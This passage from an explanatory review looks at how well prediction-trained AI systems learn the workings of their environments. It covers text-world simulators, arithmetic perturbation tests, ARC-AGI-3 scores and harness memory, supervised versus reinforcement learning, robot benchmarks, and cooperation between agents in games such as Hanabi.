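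The network that received more past positions also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. The choice makes little difference for undisturbed orbits, but it would matter if a collision knocked a planet onto a new path. A network that calculates the force from the two latest positions could soon predict the new path correctly, whereas one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mostly be fitting the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect only the force model to generalise to radically new situations, but they did not test this. Their simulations were also simpler than the earlier ones, since every planet orbited the same sun and the force depended only on distance.

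### Simulating environments in text

A language model can also learn to predict what will happen after an agent acts. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) two open models on records of a GPT-4o agent's actions in text environments and the responses it received. The records included the agent's failures. In most environments, they used 40,000 to 70,000 recorded episodes.

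The first two columns of figures in the table below show how often a model predicted the environment's next reply exactly. For the last column, the researchers let several agents plan inside the simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated their actions in the real environment. The column shows the success rate of the repeated actions divided by the agents' success rate when acting in the real environment from the start.

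| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Success of repeated plans, relative to real play |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | – |

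After fine-tuning, a model with seven billion parameters predicted far more accurately than a much stronger model given a few examples. Agents did about as well in the ALFWorld simulator as in the real environment, even when the layout or type of room was new, so the model had not simply memorised the rooms in its training records.

Much of the drop in the last three rows probably comes from missing information. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not in the other environments, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not yet see. Without that description, a model that has learned how drawers work still can't predict what is inside a particular one. Similarly, learning how shopping sites work isn't enough to predict which products a WebShop search will return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the figure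 for GPT-4o's plans rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Exact matching also penalises correct replies that are worded differently, especially in TextWorld and StableToolBench.

These simulators learned only by prediction, but their training records contain actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the same kind of training can teach a model both what an agent tends to do and what its actions lead to. GPT-4o chose its actions based on text that is also in the record, so nothing hidden influenced both its choices and their results, unlike in the two-box example.

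The simulators worked less well for weaker agents, whose actions differed more from GPT-4o's. In SciWorld, the plans GPT-4o-mini made with a simulator trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's episodes succeeded 0.49 times as often as its real play. Training the simulator on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised this ratio to 0.81. The average ratio for four agents outside the training data rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but some of them did not benefit.

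### Changing the wording and the numbers

Researchers rarely know the exact process behind ordinary text, so they often test large language models by altering problems the models can already solve. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school arithmetic questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same reasoning. It tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview.

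The models were more sensitive to new numbers than to new names. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the new versions, perhaps because the originals were in the training data. GPT-4o's average drop was negligible. The researchers also stress that scores varied between versions, by more than 12 percentage points for one model, Gemma2-9B. But a model with an independent 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would typically have a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions. The variation is therefore little evidence of why these models made mistakes.

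Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65 per cent. A question about the total number of apples in a basket might mention, for example, that five of them are small. Showing the models several examples of the same question did not solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had mostly been trained on questions without irrelevant information, so they had learned to turn every number into a step of the calculation. They conclude that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. It is plausible that the models were imitating, but their errors don't show that they can't reason at all, because a pupil who can reason might make the same mistake.

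*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, works outside the training distribution. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then changed the task, the length of the problems or their format. They found that the reasoning broke down outside the training distribution, and called it "a brittle mirage" in those cases. The training distribution in such an environment is narrow by design, so almost any change falls outside it. A large model trained on much of the internet has seen many more tasks and formats, so it is harder to tell what would be new to it.

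These results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, since GSM-Symbolic tested models that are now two years old. The closest recent evidence is on causal questions, and it is mixed. GPT-5.2 rarely fell for causal traps, but familiar variable names still helped the models in nearly every *Caliper* test.

It is also unclear how far studies of small networks apply to large ones. A small network can show that prediction alone is sometimes enough to learn a process, as Othello-GPT did, or that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee that the network has learned the process, as the orbit network did. But the orbit network was trained only on orbits, whereas a large language model has been trained on textbooks that state Newton's law and can write out a calculation before it answers.

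Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this in 2025. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the rest. Anyone who noticed that the values followed an inverse-square law could have calculated the others, but most of the models' predictions were poor. This suggests that a model that knows a law from books won't necessarily apply it unprompted. But the test used only five solar systems, and the models are more than a year old, so it doesn't show how often current models fail in this way.

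### What favours learning the process

The clearest pattern is that networks trained on random actions did better than those trained on championship games or shortest routes. Li and colleagues also trained an Othello network on about 112,000 championship games. It made illegal choices 5.17 per cent of the time, and the probe's lowest error was 9.4 per cent. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of that network's moves with random legal ones, only 5 per cent of its games remained legal throughout, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games. The taxi network trained on random walks had the same advantage over the one trained on shortest routes.

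Both comparisons also involve different amounts of data. The random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by almost 180 to one, and the random-walk taxi network was larger and trained on more routes than the network it was compared with. But more data and a larger network did not make up for the lack of variety in a third taxi network's routes. That network was as large as the random-walk network and trained on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic. When 1 per cent of its directions were replaced, it completed only 52 per cent of its routes legally.

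Random actions help for the same reason that setting a lamp by a coin toss does. An expert's moves depend on the position and on a plan, so a network can predict many of them from habits that go with good play. Random legal moves follow no plan, so a network can predict which ones are possible only by keeping track of the board. Random play also reaches the same position by many different paths. Ordinary records are harder to learn from because people nearly always act for a purpose. Records from several different agents are a partial substitute for random actions, as the SciWorld simulator showed.

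Whether a network learns the process also depends on whether it needs the process to predict well. Legal moves in Othello depend on the colours of discs across the board, so a network that tracks them predicts better. Planetary positions can be predicted from an ellipse, without a force. Similarly, distinguishing two Othello boards that allow the same moves only helps a network if the difference affects a later prediction. We should therefore expect a network to learn as much of the process as it needs for its predictions, and otherwise to learn whatever is easiest.

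How researchers present the data partly determines what a network learns most easily. In a simplified version of the orbit task, Liu and colleagues measured how well a network learned the order of the intervals representing positions. Their results imply that doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good internal map. Enlarging the network's internal representation soon stopped helping, while using fewer intervals helped a great deal. An engineer can sometimes make such a choice without knowing the law in advance. Limiting the network to the two most recent positions is a stronger hint, since it assumes that the distant past doesn't matter.

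Even the successful networks learned a process whose rules never changed. A detour moves the taxi to another street, and an edit puts a different disc on the board, but the street map and the rules of Othello stay the same. A network can pass both tests and still have no way to detect that a street has become one-way or that the players have agreed on a new rule. It would have to infer the change from what happens afterward.

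## How do current agents fare in environments they have not seen?

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to work out the rules by acting and seeing what happens. In early 2026, the best language models were very bad at this in at least one widely used set of games. By September, one of them played almost all of those games as efficiently as a typical successful human player, provided it could remember its own reasoning.

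### Games without instructions

The games come from ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each one shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can change the grid by pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would be of little use. They wanted random play to solve each level, apart from the introductory ones, at most once in 10,000 attempts.

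Twenty-five of the games are public. Official scores for commercial models come from another 55, which the foundation keeps private. The private games are harder than the public ones and different by design.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is therefore true of people as a group, not of each person.

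The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If h is the number of actions taken by the median person who finished a level, and a is the number taken by the model, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Reasoning between moves is free. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. To save money, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions. Any level a model does finish is therefore worth at least 4 per cent of its maximum, and a score near zero means that the model hardly finished any.

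### The scores in 2026

The first column of scores below comes from the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The second comes from a different set-up. A dash means no score is given here.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
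| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, which it could have reached by finishing only the first level of about four of the 55 games at human speed. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported only 0.25 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.37 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came first. At that time, the foundation compared models with the second-best of ten people. It later switched to the median of those who finished, which presumably explains Opus 4.6's higher score.

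Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 then nearly quadrupled the record. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures are less certain because they come from a short news article, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles without interaction, the best score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to about 90 per cent by July 2026.

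The average person would also score below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline excludes everyone who gave up on a level.

### How much may the model remember?

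A harness is the software that shows the model each frame and carries out the model's moves. It also determines what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies.

OpenAI objected in July that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could look back over about 40 frames at most. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

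The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, but the lower score comes from the harder private games. The article also reports that François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, replied that he accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. The foundation had good reason to make this distinction, because with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on three of the public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game and stayed at 0 in another.

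ARC Prize now publishes results for both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

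The Standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies. But the adapter result is better evidence of whether a current agent can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and human testers are allowed to remember what they were thinking. The 37-point gap is consistent with the earlier theorems about what an agent must remember. Memory mattered more here than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, well above its best score without the adapter.

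### What produced the gains?

The companies have not disclosed enough for outsiders to say exactly what caused the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement.

Some evidence suggests that predicting text was not enough by itself to solve unfamiliar puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly on the original 2019 ARC puzzles in March 2026, even though models and training data had grown for years. Scores rose once models began to work through a problem before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a similar approach in the best entries to the foundation's 2025 competition, which proposed a solution, checked it against feedback and tried again.

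ARC Prize found from Astra's records that it wrote down the rules of a game in a shorthand it made up as it went along. One plan listed, in order, which coloured mechanisms to extend and which to shorten. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened.

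These programs are a world model in a stronger sense than the theorems require. Astra wrote the model out and planned with it, so an observer doesn't have to reconstruct it from Astra's choices. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody built the rules of these games or a causal graph into the system. This counts against the critics' view that designers must supply such a model.

But Astra's result doesn't show that passive prediction is enough, because Astra had been trained with reinforcement learning, could reason before it moved, and acted in the game it was learning. Every move was an intervention whose result it could see. The result is consistent with the view that a system can learn how to investigate from other people's records, as the agents that imitated experiments did, but still needs to do the investigating itself. We can't tell from it how much of Astra's skill came from records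 and how much from trial and error.

### Examples or trial and error?

To compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained the same model each way and then changed the rules of its tasks (*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, 2025). In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow a route through city streets, giving its moves as compass directions in training and as left and right turns in the test.

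Both versions started from the same model, which had already learned from examples how to format its answers. One version then trained on more examples. The other tried out answers and received rewards for correct ones. Their accuracy under the changed rules, when the task came as text, was:

| | Starting model | More training on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
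| Street navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Training on examples made the model much worse at navigating under the new rule, while reinforcement learning made it better. In the card game, reinforcement learning helped only a little. Reinforcement learning also depended on the earlier training on examples, because without that training the model did not follow instructions well enough to earn rewards.

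Unchanging instructions in training explain the result more simply than a general weakness of learning from examples does. The instructions stated the card values, so the model only had to read them. But the values had always been the same in training, so a model could do just as well by ignoring them, as the CoinRun agents could by ignoring the coin. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the instructions varied during training, models that learned only from examples handled new instructions well. Including worked reasoning in the examples also helped with harder puzzles. Models trained with both varied instructions and worked reasoning matched or beat those trained with reinforcement learning.

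So in these two games, a system that had only learned to predict did as well after a shift as one that had learned by trial and error. But someone had to know what to vary, as with moving the coin.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely than the original models to solve a problem on the first attempt. But when both were given many attempts, the original models solved more problems. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show that the same is true of later systems, which are trained this way for much longer.

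### An agent trained to adapt

Reinforcement learning can also teach adaptation from scratch. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team showed this with an agent called AdA in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team trained AdA in simulated 3D worlds that allowed more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks, many with hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third.

AdA could attempt each task several times and kept its memory between attempts, so an experiment that earned no reward at first could help it later. During training, an automatic curriculum selected tasks at the limit of the agent's ability. In the tests, AdA worked out the hidden rules of new tasks within a few minutes. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved over successive attempts about as quickly as people did. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change during the tests, so everything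 it learned about a new task was in its memory.

AdA adapted better when it was trained on a larger pool of tasks, which supports those who argue for varied experience. But the new tasks in its tests used the same kinds of objects and rules as its training tasks, so the results show only that it can adapt within one very large family of worlds.

### Looking around first

It may matter when an agent explores. Most language-model agents start on the task at once and learn about their surroundings along the way. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had agents explore first. Each agent moved around to find out where things were and what could be done with them, wrote this down as a "map", and then attempted the task with the map in view. The agents that started on the task at once got the same total number of steps.

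Exploring first helped in most tests. In ALFWorld, the simulated household from the last section, it raised the success rate of a small, four-billion-parameter model from 58.5 to 71.5 per cent. Telling the same model to keep a map while it worked raised the rate only to 61.9 per cent. Strong models had less room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, went from 96.6 to 99.6 per cent.

Exploring first improved Opus 4.6's score on 22 of the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, but the scores remained low. The highest score on any game was 11.59 per cent, and the average over all 25 rose from about 0.8 to 4.3 per cent.

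Later results count against Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a more capable model working in the ordinary way would still have the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness without a separate exploration phase, and Opus 5 and Astra did much better on the private games. Liu and colleagues also use Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing to explain why the ordinary agents fail, but those agents act too, and see the results. The study therefore compares two ways of scheduling interventions.

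Their training experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned the small model on about 2,000 recordings of agents that first explored and then acted, and a copy of it on 2,000 recordings of experts who went straight to the goal. They then moved the objects the agents were looking for partway through the task:

| ALFWorld | Expert recordings | Explore-then-act recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, nothing moved | 78.2% | 87.1% |
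| Success rate, objects moved | 64.8% | 79.5% |
| Looked elsewhere after the move | 69.0% | 80.9% |
| Average further steps after the move | 13.0 | 7.3 |

Both copies learned passively, by predicting recorded actions. The copy trained on recordings that included exploration lost 7.6 percentage points after the shift, compared with 13.4 for the other. An expert who already knows where the cup is doesn't search for it, so an imitator has little chance to learn how to search. Part of the advantage may simply come from having more data, because the explore-then-act recordings averaged about 51 steps, which is probably longer than the expert recordings.

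### Practice on similar games

The most serious doubt about the ARC results is that the models may have been trained on similar games. A company can have a model generate thousands of puzzles and try to solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After enough rounds, few puzzles of that kind will differ much from those the model has trained on.

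The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. The puzzles represent colours as numbers. As one piece of evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 referred to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour.

ARC-AGI-3's format was public before Anthropic finished Opus 5. The Decoder therefore considers it plausible that Anthropic trained the model specifically for this benchmark, though there is no proof. It also reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other leading models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a puzzle that combined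 rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the same genre. But Witness is one person's benchmark, and a single puzzle is weak evidence for that explanation.

Defenders can answer that the foundation made its private games different from the public ones and from each other. To check that two games were distinct, the designers compared the length of one program that solved both with the combined length of two programs that each solved one. If the single program was less than half the combined length, the games were probably too similar. Practice on invented games may therefore have taught the models how to learn a new game, as it did with AdA, rather than how to solve these particular games.

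OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. This is weaker evidence that the model can handle unseen environments than it sounds, because players have written a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, which has been popular for years.

Practice of this kind does not make the result less useful to someone who needs an agent for puzzle games. But to show that an agent can cope with *any* new environment, we would need tests in genres that the developers had no reason to prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 is also narrow in that its games are deterministic and have closed-ended rules and goals, as ARC Prize notes. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

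### How much experience does it take?

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) calls learning by trial and error "notoriously sample-inefficient", meaning that it needs a lot of experience. The CoinRun agents, for example, trained for 200 million steps. The foundation expected that people would still need less experience than models even after models could finish the games.

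Within a new game, leading agents no longer need more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understood a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as people.

This count starts with the first move, so it leaves out the model's training. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the test, and it is hard to see how to compare that with training. The cost is easier to compare. Astra's run at this setting cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

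### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robots have to deal with friction, weight and fragile objects as well as rules. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong describes the results in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The models controlled the robot by writing programs, while separate software kept it balanced. They practiced each of ten tasks five times and could save instructions for themselves. They were then tested with the room layout, lighting and other details changed.

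All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall score, 71 out of 100, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed five dishes in total in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main difficulty was grasping. When a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of using its fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

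These failures show that a model can work out the rules of an abstract game and still lack the physical skill for an ordinary household task. They don't show that the models relied on correlations that broke in a new room, because navigation worked in the new rooms, and a robot that can't grasp a shirt would presumably fail in a familiar laundry room too.

Some of the difficulty comes from the controls. In a test with real robotic arms by Robocurve, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With new tools that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. But the bench test did not involve new surroundings, and the humanoid existed only in simulation, so we can't tell from either result how such a robot would do in a kitchen it has not seen.

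### Learning after deployment

Dupoux and colleagues also argue that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once they are in use. When the world changes, human experts have to collect new data and retrain the model. They don't think larger training sets can solve this, because real environments keep changing and always contain rare cases that nobody recorded. They contrast these models with children, who switch between watching, trying things out and asking questions, without anyone preparing data for them.

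Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that an agent must stay in continual contact with its environment, because the world is too large and changeable for any internal model to capture. In an example they borrow from Goddu and colleagues, a system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that red follows yellow. But if the light breaks, or somebody needs to stop the traffic, the system "has nothing to fall back on", whereas an agent that learns by acting can try something and see what happens.

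This is a good argument against relying on a system that only predicts, such as a video generator. It is weaker against an agent like Astra, which pressed unfamiliar buttons to find out what they did. Rafiee and Sutton add that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. That is probably true, but an agent can get such a signal from its environment. Astra's maze programs, for example, compared its predictions with the next frame.

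Most deployed models do learn "essentially nothing" in their weights after deployment. But AdA and Astra learned new rules with their weights fixed, by keeping them in memory, and the models that controlled the humanoid saved instructions from their practice runs for later use. An agent could keep a library of such notes and programs for years, though nobody has shown that this would work as well as learning in the weights. Summaries lose detail, a growing library becomes harder to search, and written notes may be a poor way to store a physical skill such as grasping. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test any of this, because what a player learns in one game is of little use in the next.

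## Does dealing with other agents demand more than learned patterns?

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same while a player works them out, but people and other AI systems may change their behavior in response to an agent's. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists three ways in which social environments differ from physical ones. Agents can't observe each other's mental states. Beliefs about a situation can change it, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Shared norms also partly determine what happens next.

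### Opponents who respond

Records of how others have behaved can mislead an agent that is about to change its own behaviour. Suppose a footballer scores 90 per cent of penalties when the goalkeeper dives away from the ball and 50 per cent when the goalkeeper dives towards it. In past matches, goalkeepers dived to the kicker's left 70 per cent of the time. On these figures, kicking right should succeed 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78 per cent of the time, and kicking left only 62 per cent. But if the footballer therefore always kicks right, goalkeepers will learn to dive that way, and the success rate will fall to 50 per cent. Choosing a side by coin toss before each kick would give 70 per cent whatever the goalkeepers did.

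A short experiment wouldn't reveal the problem. If the footballer kicks right a few times, the results show only how goalkeepers behave before they know about the habit. Kicking right a few times is a different intervention from adopting a policy of kicking right, because goalkeepers respond to the policy. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data can't show the effect of a new government policy if people change their behaviour in response to it.

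Causal games extend causal influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utility. To predict the effect of an intervention, we need to know whether it comes before or after the players choose their policies. If someone secretly swaps in a heavier ball just before the kick, both players' policies stay the same. But if the league announces the change a month earlier, both may choose new policies, so we also need to know how they choose to predict the effect.

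A good player may not need a causal model of the opponent, since the coin toss works without one. An agent can find strategies of this kind through self-play, in which it trains with a copy of itself or a partner that learns alongside it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that when self-play converges, it finds a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, including unfamiliar ones. Cooperation lacks this guarantee because there are often several equally good ways to cooperate, and the partners have to choose the same one.

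### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one. If they pull the same lever, they earn what it pays, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 and look alike, and the tenth pays 0.9.

Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 every time. Cross-play tests pairs of agents from separate training runs. If each has settled on one of the nine, the two match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both had learned to pull the odd lever, they would have earned 0.9. Self-play doesn't lead agents to the odd lever, because a pair that trains together can always earn more by settling on one of the nine.

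Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, makes the agent train with a partner whose choices the program randomly relabels. Let π¹ and π² be the two players' policies, J their expected reward, and Φ the set of relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), while other-play maximises

the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ.

In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine levers that pay 1 but must leave the odd one in place. If both policies always pull the same one of the nine, the relabelled partner matches one time in nine, and the average payoff is 0.11. If both always pull the odd lever, relabelling makes no difference and the average payoff is 0.9. If each pulls the odd lever with probability p, the average payoff is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1. The odd lever would be the best choice as long as it paid more than 1/9.

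The self-play agents fail for a different reason than the CoinRun agents, whose training didn't show whether the coin or the end of the level earned the reward. The self-play agents have learned the reward for each lever, so a causal model of the machine would add nothing. They lack a basis for predicting which lever a stranger will choose, and experimenting on the levers wouldn't provide one. Other-play relies on an assumption about the partner, which the designers build into training by supplying a list of the game's symmetries. This gives the critics some support, since self-play alone doesn't find the solution, although the designers don't have to supply a causal graph.

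### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each of five colours in order, and three mistakes end the game. They can give a limited number of hints about the colour or rank of a partner's cards. Agents that train together often turn these hints into private codes. In one example from Hu and colleagues, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card".

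Swapping the colours leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so other-play can shuffle the colours in training. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network's structure and random starting values:

| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
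| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, the agents learned to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. Hu and colleagues think this encouraged them to act on information about the cards instead of on codes. The prediction task alone improved cross-play more than other-play did, which counts against blaming predictive objectives for failures in cross-play.

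The researchers also had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The test was small, but both agents played the same decks, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values, so an agent can do well with near-copies of itself and still be a poor partner for people.

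In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether other-play agents also cooperate when their code differs. They used another cooperative game, Yokai, and kept the 11 of their 22 implementations that learned to play well enough. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different ones averaged 4.85. This is encouraging for designers who agree to use other-play, but it doesn't show how well the agents would do with people or with agents trained by another method.

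### Good predictors, poor partners

If strangers are hard to deal with because their habits are unfamiliar, an agent could study records of what people do. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hanabi games from an online platform. The researchers trained artificial partners to imitate the players in more than 100,000 two-player games, then improved them with reinforcement learning while keeping their play close to that of humans. Other researchers could use only 1,858 of the games to prepare their own agents, which then played 1,000 games with the human-like partners. In this test, three mistakes in a game reduce its score to zero.

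The last column below gives each method's error when it had to predict the moves of real people, measured as cross-entropy, where lower is better:

| Method, two players | Uses human games | Average score with human-like partners | Error in predicting people's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitator | Yes | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-play | No | 13.91 | 7.81 |
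| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Imitation alone played worst with the human-like partners, although it predicted people best. Off-belief learning, which trains agents not to treat each other's moves as private codes, played best with these partners and used no human games.

Part of the reason is that imitators cope badly with situations missing from the records, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Even imitators that learned from the full set of two-player games scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of games with copies of themselves. In three-player games, where imitators had fewer recorded games to learn from, they scored zero in 66 to 76 per cent.

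But the same records may be more useful for simulating a partner to practise with than as a policy to copy. The method in the second row first trains an imitator, then uses trial and error to find the best way of playing with it. When the imitator learned from the full dataset, this method scored 22.59, more than off-belief learning. The comparison favours it, though, because the test partners also learned from that dataset.

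### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar kitchens?

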